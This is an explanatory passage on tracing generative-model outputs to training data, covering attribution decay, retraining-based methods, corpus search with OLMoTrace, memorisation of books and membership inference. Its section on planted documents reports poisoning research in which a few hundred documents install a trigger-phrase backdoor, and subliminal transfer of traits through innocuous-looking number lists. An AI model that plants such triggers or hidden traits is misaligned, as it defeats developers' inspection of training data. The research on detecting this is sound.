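They also tested the common practice of attributing a generated image to the training image it most resembles. If the attribution is correct, they argue, a generator that never trained on the matching image should produce something else, and the nearest match should change. They estimate the false attribution rate as

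FAR = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the nearest match stays the same after the experimenter removes the matching item from training, and p₂ is the same probability after the experimenter removes a random other item. Dividing by p₂ corrects for changes unrelated to the match. For example, if the match stayed the same in 72 of 100 cases after its own removal and in 90 of 100 after a random removal, the rate would be 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. In the experiments, the rate rose as the training set grew, almost without interruption for the digits and the pictures of clothing.

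This is good evidence that a model's output can resemble a training example without depending on it. But "false" is too strong when the data are redundant. If twenty documents give the Moon's diameter and removing any one of them wouldn't change the model's answer, the test would count an attribution to each of them as false, including those the model learned the figure from. The rate measures how often the nearest match was unnecessary, and an unnecessary match may still have helped train the model to produce the image.

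Dai and Gifford limit their conclusion to single images, people and artists, and say that it does not rule out attribution to larger groups. The whole training set, the largest possible group, is always responsible for the output. They leave open whether there is a useful grouping between a single artist and the whole training set. They also point out that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many influential items at once, so a method can perform well in these tests and still fail to find a single responsible item.

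They conjecture that redundancy in the training data causes the decay. If so, removing duplicates would make outputs easier to attribute, and the decay should also occur in other types of model, because redundancy is a property of the data. The MIT announcement describes the case of large language models as an open question. Exact invariance could be more common in text, because a short factual answer has only a few tokens and can stay identical even when the probabilities behind it change slightly. The study did not test this.

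### Credit and copyright

The study appeared during several copyright cases over training data. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) mentions the suit by Disney, NBCUniversal and DreamWorks against the image generator Midjourney, and The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Dai and Gifford suggest that if a developer has collected enough data, unattributability "ostensibly" refutes a claim of access, which is one of the elements of copyright infringement.

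This argument looks weak. Access ordinarily means that the alleged copier had an opportunity to see the work, and a developer who put a painting in the training set had that opportunity, whether or not the painting affected a particular output. The experiments bear on whether an output depended on the painting. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, similarly separates liability for an output from liability for the training, and writes that the findings do not exonerate the training. In the same column, Dai calls the situation ironic: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

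He also concedes that the model would not exist if all the artists withdrew their work together. In the MIT announcement, he argues that if no single removal changes the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one item. That may be a good reason not to pay one artist for one image, but it doesn't show that the artists as a group contributed nothing.

Removing a work's own files can leave traces of the work elsewhere in the training data. Yavuz asks whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if the developer removed all of Hockney's paintings. Dai replies that the case is speculative, but the generator could do so if traces of the painting remained in the data. Parodies and photographs with the painting in the background might be enough. Melcher makes the same point about the *Mona Lisa*, arguing that if an output is recognisably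 that painting, the information must have come from the training data, even if no single file was necessary. The output in Yavuz's example would then still depend on Hockney's painting, through other people's copies of it. To measure this dependence, the experimenter would have to identify and remove everything derived from the painting.

The most practical disagreement is over Dai and Gifford's procedure for producing unattributable images, which generates images repeatedly, calculates the radius of each, and keeps one whose radius is small enough. Gifford says that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs do not derive from particular people or works. Melcher thinks this treats untraceability as a form of compliance and uses the size of the collection as legal protection. The guarantee is narrow in any case. An image in a style shared by a hundred artists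 could easily pass the test, because no single artist's work would be necessary to produce it.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in the announcement, says that reliable attribution would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. He expects attribution to fail for the interesting models, so he thinks courts will have to assess copying in other ways. Melcher concludes that developers must record what they use before training, because afterwards there is nothing to retrieve. The case for such records is strong, but Melcher's reason is overstated, since a developer who still has the data can train again without a whole group of works and measure the difference.

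### Filtering the text of a language model

Experimenters often choose a grammatical pattern or a fact, filter out the training sentences that contain it, and train a new language model on the rest.

Misra and Mahowald's 2024 experiment shows how a second round of filtering can help explain the results of the first. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained without any such phrases still preferred them to scrambled versions. Misra and Mahowald then made further versions of the corpus without related patterns, such as "a few days", in which "a" also precedes a plural. Models trained on these versions learned the unusual phrase less well, so the earlier models had apparently learned it partly from the related patterns.

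This result is more informative than the pattern's survival alone, because the second filter tests a specific alternative source. After the first filter, the search might simply have missed some examples. The same approach could be applied to the roughly 400 facts that Sindlinger and colleagues' model still got right after they deleted the sentences most directly about those facts. An experimenter could find and remove text from which a model might infer the facts, then train again. However, each further hypothesis requires another training run, and results from small models trained on modest corpora do not establish how much indirect evidence a commercial model uses.

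A filter can also remove more than the experimenter intends. Deleting every sentence about Warsaw removes other facts about Poland and examples of grammar. A useful control is to delete an equal amount of unrelated text instead and train again. If that model also lacks the fact being tested, its absence probably has little to do with the sentences about Warsaw.

### Planted documents and hidden traits

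Some experiments add training data instead of removing it. They also compare a model trained with certain documents to one trained without them, but the experimenter knows exactly which documents differ between the two training sets.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that taught language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A few hundred documents were enough. The number needed was almost the same for models of several sizes, although the larger models trained on far more text and the planted documents were therefore a smaller share of it.

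This is compatible with attribution decay because the experiments test different kinds of output. An ordinary picture of a face draws on features that thousands of training images share, whereas the response to an invented trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so other text cannot replace them. Removing just one of several hundred planted documents might still make little difference, because the behaviour depends on the group. The size of a corpus alone therefore doesn't determine whether part of it can measurably influence an output.

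In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that the data responsible for a model's behavior may not look relevant to it. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then used them to train a second model that had started from the same weights as the first. The second model also came to prefer owls. Numbers from a model without the trait did not have this effect.

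The transfer depended on the two models starting from the same or closely matched weights. A rough explanation is that giving the first model its trait moves its weights in a certain direction, and this slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. When a second model with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction. Training on the same numbers does not have this effect on a model that started from different weights.

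A search of the number lists for "owl" would find nothing, and a reader would see nothing in them to suggest a preference for owls. Training with and without the lists can still easily show that the preference depends on them. Filtering by subject can therefore miss the source of a trait, and more careful searching would not fix this. If a developer removed every document about owls but kept the number lists, the preference could survive, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it did not come from the training data. The experiment used data that one model generated for another, so it does not show that ordinary documents written by people pass on hidden traits in the same way.

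### Predicting a removal by differentiating through training

Each retraining run shows the effect of only one removal. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) aim to predict the effects of many possible removals from a single calculation. Normally, a model retrained without an item also differs from the original because of chance. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that each version of the training data leads to exactly one model. They call this single-model attribution, which concerns how this particular model would have turned out rather than how a newly trained one would behave on average.

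Give each training item i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. An item with weight 1 counts normally, and an item with weight 0 is absent. The finished model's loss on a query is then a function f of all these weights. MAGIC estimates the effect of removing a set S of items by

f(without S) − f(with everything) ≈ − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the items i in S

Each derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ measures how the loss on the query would change if the weight of item i increased slightly. The standard influence function computes these derivatives from the finished model, assuming that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC computes them by differentiating through the actual training run.

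The calculation starts with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state of the model and works backwards through training. For each step, the program loads the state before that step and the batch used in it. It calculates how a change in the weight of each item in the batch would have affected the final loss through that step. It then calculates how sensitive the final loss is to the earlier state, and uses the result for the step before. Adding up each item's contributions across all steps gives the derivative of the final loss with respect to that item's weight.

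In an invented two-step example of this, the "model" is again one number, its estimate of the Moon's diameter in kilometres, which is also the output of interest. The estimate starts at 3,400, and each step moves it halfway towards the figure in one document. Document A gives 3,480 and moves the estimate to 3,440. Document B then gives 3,470 and moves it to 3,455.

The calculation runs backwards from the second step, which added 15, so B's influence is 15. The first step added 40, but the second step halved the distance between the estimate and B's figure, so only half of that change survived and A's influence is 20. MAGIC would predict a final estimate of 3,435 without A and 3,440 without B, and training again with one document missing gives exactly these numbers. If both are removed, the sum of the influences predicts 3,420, but the true result is 3,400, because without B nothing halves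 the effect of A. The derivatives are exact in both cases, and the error comes from adding them as if the documents did not interact.

To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training items, retrained, and compared the actual loss with the predicted loss. With 1% of the items removed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate for larger removals, such as 20% of the data, as the example with two documents would suggest.

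These are very good results for a known training run, though the language tests covered fine-tuning, not the original training on a large corpus. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivatives. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so developers have to adapt them. A simple workaround is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

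Random removals are also an easier test than the Moon question, because a random 1% of a corpus will almost never contain all twenty documents that give the Moon's diameter. Since MAGIC also adds up individual effects, it could badly underestimate the effect of removing all twenty, even though its derivatives are exact.

### The cost for each answer

In practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model to score all training items for one query. Ilyas and Engstrom needed about 15 minutes on one graphics processor to analyse a single prediction of the image classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC, two of the approximate methods, took 20 to 100 times as long. But their computation stays nearly constant as the number of queries grows, while MAGIC has to go through the training run again for each one. For 500 queries, it would need as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training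 runs. For a large language model, analysing even one answer could take several times as much computation as the original training, if the method worked at that scale at all.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by analysing queries in combination. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can calculate the influence of every training item on a weighted sum of many queries' losses. The method runs a limited number of these passes, called replays, and each produces one combined list of scores. The software then approximates each query's own list with the closest mixture of the combined lists. Finding this mixture without knowing the query's own list takes one additional forward pass through training for each replay.

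The choice of combinations depends on the purpose. Some queries have much larger influence scores than others, so the sum of squared errors mostly reflects those queries, and a table of scores with a low total error can still give poor predictions for most queries. Chen and colleagues designed one method, MAGE, for this error measure and another, SPELL, to give every query equal weight and predict the results of retraining. For the image classifier, with 100 replays for 500 queries, MAGE reproduced the table of scores with a relative error of 0.16, against 0.78 for SPELL. But SPELL's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the results of retraining, against 0.34 for MAGE.

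The following correlations are for 500 queries, after the removal of a random 1% of the training items.

| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL kept less than half of MAGIC's correlation, but it still did better than other methods that used the same number of replays. Random combinations of queries reached 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 replays. The sketched methods may be useful to a developer who wants a rough picture of hundreds of outputs, but they don't reduce the computation needed to trace a single answer. The language model in these tests had 92 million weights, and Chen and colleagues traced its predictions only to the 2,048 short passages they had fine-tuned it on.

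## Searching an open training corpus for the words of an answer

Retraining and its approximations take too much computation well below the scale of a model with 32 billion weights and trillions of training tokens, but searching those tokens for the words of an answer takes seconds. The search only works if the developer has published the whole training corpus, which rules out nearly all commercial models and most open-weight ones. For models such as OLMo, anyone can find out whether a sentence was in the training data, how often it occurred and which documents contained it.

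### A sorted list of every position

Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every search would be far too slow, so *Infini-gram* (2024), the search engine behind OLMoTrace, uses a suffix array. A suffix array is a list with one entry for each token in the corpus, and each entry stands for all the text from that token onwards. The software sorts the list once, much as a dictionary sorts words, so that all occurrences of a phrase end up next to each other. To find a phrase, the software checks the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

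The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list. For the OLMo corpus, the index is about 32 terabytes, and Liu and colleagues store it on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks.

An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 stretches of text, any of which might occur in the corpus, but OLMoTrace needs only one search for each starting position. It looks up the text from that position to the end of the answer. This text is usually missing from the corpus, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list. The entry that shares the longest beginning with it must be directly before or after that place, so the software only has to compare the text with these two neighbours.

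### One sentence, step by step

Suppose that a corpus consists of three short documents, and that each word is one token.

- Document A: "the moon is 3,475 kilometres wide"
- Document B: "the lorry drove 3,475 kilometres across spain"
- Document C: "the diameter of the moon is twice 1,737.5 kilometres"

The model answers, "the moon is 3,475 kilometres across". In the sorted list, this sentence would fall between "the lorry drove…" and "the moon is 3,475 kilometres wide". It shares one word with the first and five with the second, so the longest match starting at the answer's first word is five words long. The longest match starting at each of the other words is found the same way.

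| Search starts at | Longest match | Found in | Part of a longer match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the moon is 3,475 kilometres | A | No |
| moon | moon is 3,475 kilometres | A | Yes |
| is | is 3,475 kilometres | A | Yes |
| 3,475 | 3,475 kilometres across | B | No |
| kilometres | kilometres across | B | Yes |
| across | across | B | Yes |

The software discards the four matches that lie inside longer ones, which leaves two spans. In real answers, a span also can't continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

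The second step keeps only the rarest spans. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data, so long spans and spans with unusual words get the lowest scores. With invented but plausible frequencies, "the moon is 3,475 kilometres" might score 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ and "3,475 kilometres across" 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. OLMoTrace keeps as many spans as 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. It would keep only the first span for this sentence, and 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens.

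For each remaining span, OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents that contain it. Here it finds only document A. If thousands of documents contained the span, it would pick ten at random and could easily leave out an encyclopaedia entry that all the others had copied.

The fourth step merges overlapping spans, as well as excerpts from the same document. In a longer answer, the second step could keep both spans in the example, and the software would then highlight the whole sentence about the Moon, although no document contains it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, and their version of the software merges two spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus.

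Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, which here is the user's question and the model's answer. If documents A and B had both reached this stage, the word "moon" would help rank A first.

Searching for and retrieving documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, across 98 answers that averaged 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match), after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with those of a human expert. Of the documents ranked first, 63% scored 2 or 3. The other 37% were about something else, too general, or not informative enough, even after filtering and ranking.

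### Chance matches and missed sources

Document C supports the answer but does not appear in the results, because its longest match, "the moon is", lies inside the longer match from document A. If the model had learned the diameter from many sentences like the one in C, OLMoTrace would show none of them. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) partly addresses this with a search that tolerates replaced, added or missing words and still works on trillions of tokens. It could connect "3,475 kilometres wide" with "3,475 kilometres across", but connecting either phrase to a sentence about the radius takes arithmetic.

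The opposite problem is that common phrases match documents that have nothing to do with the answer. Barmina and colleagues measured this with sentences that did not occur in full anywhere in the training data. The longest matching span in each sentence still averaged between 6.5 and 8 tokens, depending on the corpus, and one reached 49. Even complete sentences often match. Out of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers for a language-learning collection, 826 occurred word for word in the training data of OLMo 3, a newer model. Some of these matches may come from copies of the collection itself, but many are probably sentences that people often write.

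Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace for fact checking. In their example, an answer states that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The software finds these words in the training data and can usually give the address of the original web page, so the user can read the page and judge its reliability. Even a long match isn't evidence by itself that a claim is correct, because a popular misconception would also match many pages.

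In another example from Liu and colleagues, the model solves a competition problem and correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same calculation occurs in the data used for the last stage of training. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to understand how models learn arithmetic, but a model that could do the calculation without having seen it would write the same line. It would be better to test the model on a similar calculation that doesn't occur in the data. If the model also gets that right, it probably didn't need the matching document.

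Liu and colleagues chose word-for-word search because they assumed that training text similar to an answer is likely to have influenced it. The search is a reasonable way to choose which documents to look at first, but it does not test that assumption, and they warn against treating the matches as causes.

### A trace of moral judgements

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of search to study whether a model copies its moral judgements from its training data. The researchers gave OLMo-2-32B short moral scenarios. In one, a person has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking, and the model has to judge whether this is a valid excuse. The model wrote its thought process, an explanation and a decision. The researchers traced 26,382 English responses.

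About 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the retrieved training text. Of these tokens, 86% were in the thought process, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision. The overlap was about the same for correct and incorrect judgements. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from varied training text rather than reproducing memorised judgements.

These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. A decision is only a word or a number. If it makes up 1% of a response, it would contain 1% of the copied tokens even if copying were spread evenly. The low overlap also depends on the settings, since Farid and colleagues followed OLMoTrace in limiting how many spans the search keeps for an answer of a given length. Almost every word of the responses must occur somewhere in the corpus, so a looser filter would give a much higher percentage. The limit also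 restricts how much the overlap can differ between correct and incorrect judgements.

A one-word decision can depend on training data even when the two share no distinctive text. For example, the model might have learned from thousands of advice columns that exhaustion is a good excuse, but a word-for-word search would probably not connect the word "permissible" to any of them.

Some of the matching text was also in the prompt, which is a more obvious source than the training data. Farid and colleagues put such spans in a separate category, "prompt echo", because the model may be repeating the scenario it was given.

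The retrieved documents varied greatly in relevance. The most frequent source for English responses was a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, which came up 10,923 times. One of the most frequent sources for Chinese responses was an architecture article about a restaurant, with 585 matches. Farid and colleagues rightly warn that a frequent match doesn't show that a website influenced the model's judgements.

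### Renamed variables in code

Measuring how often a search finds the right document is hard when nobody knows where a model's answer came from. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) therefore used fragments cut from code in a public training set instead of a model's output. They tested whether a search of 100,000 code snippets could find the snippet that each fragment came from.

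Models often adapt code by changing the names of variables and functions. Gurioli and colleagues imitated this by replacing words in code fragments with random strings. Each word that was longer than three characters and occurred more than twice in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout. They compared OLMoTrace with their own two-stage system, in which a small neural network first finds the 100 snippets most similar to the fragment. The system then ranks these by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

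The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, in per cent. A search earns 100 if the correct snippet comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. The table gives the average.

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better than the two-stage system on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. Longer fragments contain more names, and each replacement breaks a long match into shorter ones that many other programs share. OLMoTrace's score still rose with fragment length, but much more slowly than the two-stage system's. The two-stage system is less sensitive to renaming because a new name changes only the character sequences that overlap it.

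The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace because its tests always applied the renaming procedure, while the two-stage system's tests applied it only half the time. This probably explains little of the difference, since the two-stage system's average score fell by only four points when the probability of replacing a word rose from 10% to 60%. A bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't reorder or rewrite statements, as a model may. When a model has adapted code to a user's project, the lack of a long match is therefore poor evidence that the original code wasn't in the training data.

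### Copying with and without pressure

Many studies of memorisation try to make a model reproduce its training data, for instance by giving it the beginning of a document to continue. Such tests show what a model can reproduce, including long passages of copyrighted books, but not how often it copies in ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues compared copying in both settings, using three models with public training data. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, two-thirds of it on Danish text. OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

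They collected responses to five kinds of input:

- no prompt at all
- a single common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence from a source outside the training data but close to it in content
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

They removed sentences that occurred in the training data, so that these prompts wouldn't accidentally work like the beginning of a training document. Each kind of input produced 10,000 responses per model and corpus. They searched both the English and the Danish corpus for matches to DFM Decoder's responses, which brought the total to 200,000 traced responses. The table gives the percentage of responses with a word-for-word match of at least 50 tokens, not counting endless repetitions of one phrase.

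| Input | Comma, English corpus | DFM Decoder, English corpus | DFM Decoder, Danish corpus | OLMo 3, English corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 41.4 |
| One common word | 10.9 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sentence close to the training data | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Start of a training document | 13.6 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 |

Prompting with natural sentences led to far less copying than prompting with the openings of training documents. Fewer than one in a hundred responses to everyday sentences contained a long match. The rate was higher for sentences close to the training data, but still well below the rate for document openings.

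Barmina and colleagues express such comparisons as a propensity score:

PM = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

Here f_p is the rate of copying without pressure and f_c is the rate when the prompt is the start of a training document. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3, everyday sentences give 0.8/(0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08, while generating without a prompt gives 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or about 0.82. The score is a ratio, so a model that copies often in both conditions could have the same score as one that rarely copies in either.

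The high rates without a prompt are less alarming because much of the copied text is boilerplate that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and code. In a sample of 100 matching responses from OLMo 3, 72 consisted of coding exercises and code. In Danish, DFM Decoder often reproduced formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. But duplication explains only some of the copying. When Barmina and colleagues counted only long matches whose first 50 tokens occurred once in the training data, Comma's rate was still 6.6% without a prompt, compared with 5.1% when prompted with the start of a training document.

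None of these inputs is a sample of what people ask. Naming a book or an author without quoting the text might trigger more copying than an everyday sentence does. The models were base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and that training could change the rate in either direction. Barmina and colleagues cite an earlier study of chat models by Aerni and colleagues, which found that up to 15% of the text in responses to ordinary requests overlapped with web pages. The figures aren't comparable, because that study counted matches of only 50 characters, or about a dozen tokens.

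### Long matches and their copies

The threshold of 50 tokens helps to separate copying from coincidence, because good prediction can easily produce ten matching tokens but rarely produces 50. Barmina and colleagues cite tests by Cooper and colleagues in which OLMo 2 had to continue passages word for word. For ten-token continuations, its success rate on passages from outside its training data was about 24% of its rate on training passages. For 50-token continuations, it succeeded with 0.74% of the training passages and 0.02% of the others.

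If a model writes a long, unusual passage that was not in its prompt, and a search finds the same passage in the training data, the model very probably learned it there. The search is reliable for exact text. Barmina and colleagues tested theirs with 360 passages taken from the training data, and it found every one. In 357 cases it also retrieved the document the passage came from. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the ten that the search selected at random did not include the original.

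When the corpus contains many copies of a passage, a match shows that the passage was in the data but not which copies the model learned it from. Removing one copy might change nothing, as with the twenty documents about the Moon. A passage that occurs only once gives a much better lead, although the corpus may contain versions that differ by a word.

When the models received the start of a training document, they continued with its actual next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches in their responses came from other documents, so someone who assumed that the model was continuing the document in the prompt would usually have named the wrong source.

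A search can also help plan a removal experiment by finding and counting the documents that contain a given phrase, but it misses documents that word the same fact differently.

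## Evidence from models whose training data are closed

Someone tracing an answer from a commercial model usually cannot search the training data or retrain the model. They can still study the model's behaviour and whatever the developer discloses voluntarily, under legal requirements or in court. This evidence is sometimes enough to prove that the model has memorised a text, or that a text was in the training data.

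### The probability of fifty tokens

Memorisation can be measured without waiting for a model to recite anything. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a book and use the first 50 as the prompt. The probability that the model continues with exactly the next 50 is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first of these tokens after the prompt, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after the prompt and the first token, and so on. The software runs the whole passage through the model once and reads off the 50 probabilities. This requires either the model's weights or a service that provides the probabilities.

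The product is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of almost every token.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.00000000000009% | about 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

A model that guessed half the words of a novel correctly would be a very good predictor, but it would almost never reproduce 50 tokens of the novel in a row.

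Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as memorised if the model's probability p of generating it is at least 0.1%. To check that a model can't reach this threshold without having memorised the passage, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training. In one of them, a novel of about 62,000 overlapping passages, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. Every other passage was at least a trillion times less likely than the threshold requires. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and the results probably understate how much the models have memorised.

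The method works only for long passages. Any model that has learned the Moon's diameter will give a short answer like "3,475 kilometres" a high probability, regardless of which documents the figure came from.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They chose 100 books at random. The other 100 included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models. In each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, which gives roughly 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

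They then calculated the share of a book's text, measured in characters, that lies in at least one passage the model continues correctly with a given probability. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Share with p of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
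|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but an average over the whole collection obscures the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

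Models of similar size also memorise different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. All the Llama models were trained on Books3, but newer versions usually memorised more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Training choices evidently matter a great deal, though Cooper and colleagues can't tell which ones caused these differences.

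The score also depends on the length of the prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* passed the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, compared with nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised little of a book, and certainly not that the book was missing from its training data, as the example of *Sandman Slim* shows.

These scores are for short pieces, and a user would need half of a book already to assemble the whole book from them. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", searched for the most probable continuation, and used the model's own output as the prompt for the next piece. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of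 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case. Researchers have since extracted long passages of books from some commercial models.

When a model reproduces a text, this shows that its training data contained the text but not which file the model learned it from, as with a match in an open corpus. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could still continue four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included passages Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear widely online. The same problem affects popular novels. If Meta had left Books3 out of the training data, Llama might still have learned the most famous pages of *Harry Potter* from fan sites and reviews.

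### Testing for membership

Language models cannot reproduce passages from most of their training documents. Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data even when the model cannot reproduce it, usually by using the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model predicts it well. This test can wrongly include a standard software licence, which any model predicts well, and miss an experimental poem that the model was trained on but still predicts poorly.

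A better test compares the model's predictions of a text with those of a reference model that didn't train on it. If both models predict a licence well, we can't tell whether the first one trained on it. If the first model predicts a poem slightly better than the reference model does, it may have trained on the poem.

Testing whether such a method works requires some texts that were in the training data and some that were not, and the two groups must otherwise be alike. Many studies used older texts as members of the training data and texts published after training ended as non-members, so the groups also differed in subject and vocabulary. A program that only looked for the names of recent political leaders could sort many of the texts correctly without using the model. Das and colleagues found that classifiers with no access to the model beat the published methods on several such collections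 (discussed in Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*).

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this by drawing members and non-members at random from the same collection of web pages. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. Each trained on a random half of the pages, so for any page there were some models that had seen it and others that had not. Their method, LiRA, compares the loss of the model under test with the losses of 128 reference models and asks which group it resembles more:

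score = (likelihood of this loss if the page was in training) / (likelihood of this loss if it was not)

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. After one pass through the training data, as is common for large models, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. For the largest model it was 0.553. A second pass makes membership easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, while one pass over all of it gave 0.620.

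This method is among the strongest known, but outsiders could not use it on a commercial model because they would have to train many models of the same kind. Its modest results suggest that weaker methods would do no better, at least on texts that occur once in the training data.

### A coin flip for each pair of documents

Banaei and colleagues tested membership on a model closer to those in use. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's original training, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. They had first sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs with similar sources, lengths and difficulty for the model, then randomly chosen one document from each pair to include in the training data. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own version of the model, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for the replacements.

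For each document d, they calculated how much its average log-probability per token differed between the two models. The effect of membership is the average difference within pairs:

gain(d) = L_new(d) − L_reference(d)

effect = average over all pairs of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out document)]

The main results are for 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. The effect was 0.0221, so training on a document made each of its tokens about 2.2% more likely on average. The inserted document's likelihood increased more than its partner's in 85% of the pairs.

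If each token becomes 2.2% more likely, a 50-token passage becomes about three times as likely. For a passage in the bottom row of the first table, this would raise the probability from about 9 in 10¹⁶ to 27 in 10¹⁶. A document can therefore affect the model while remaining far below the threshold for memorisation.

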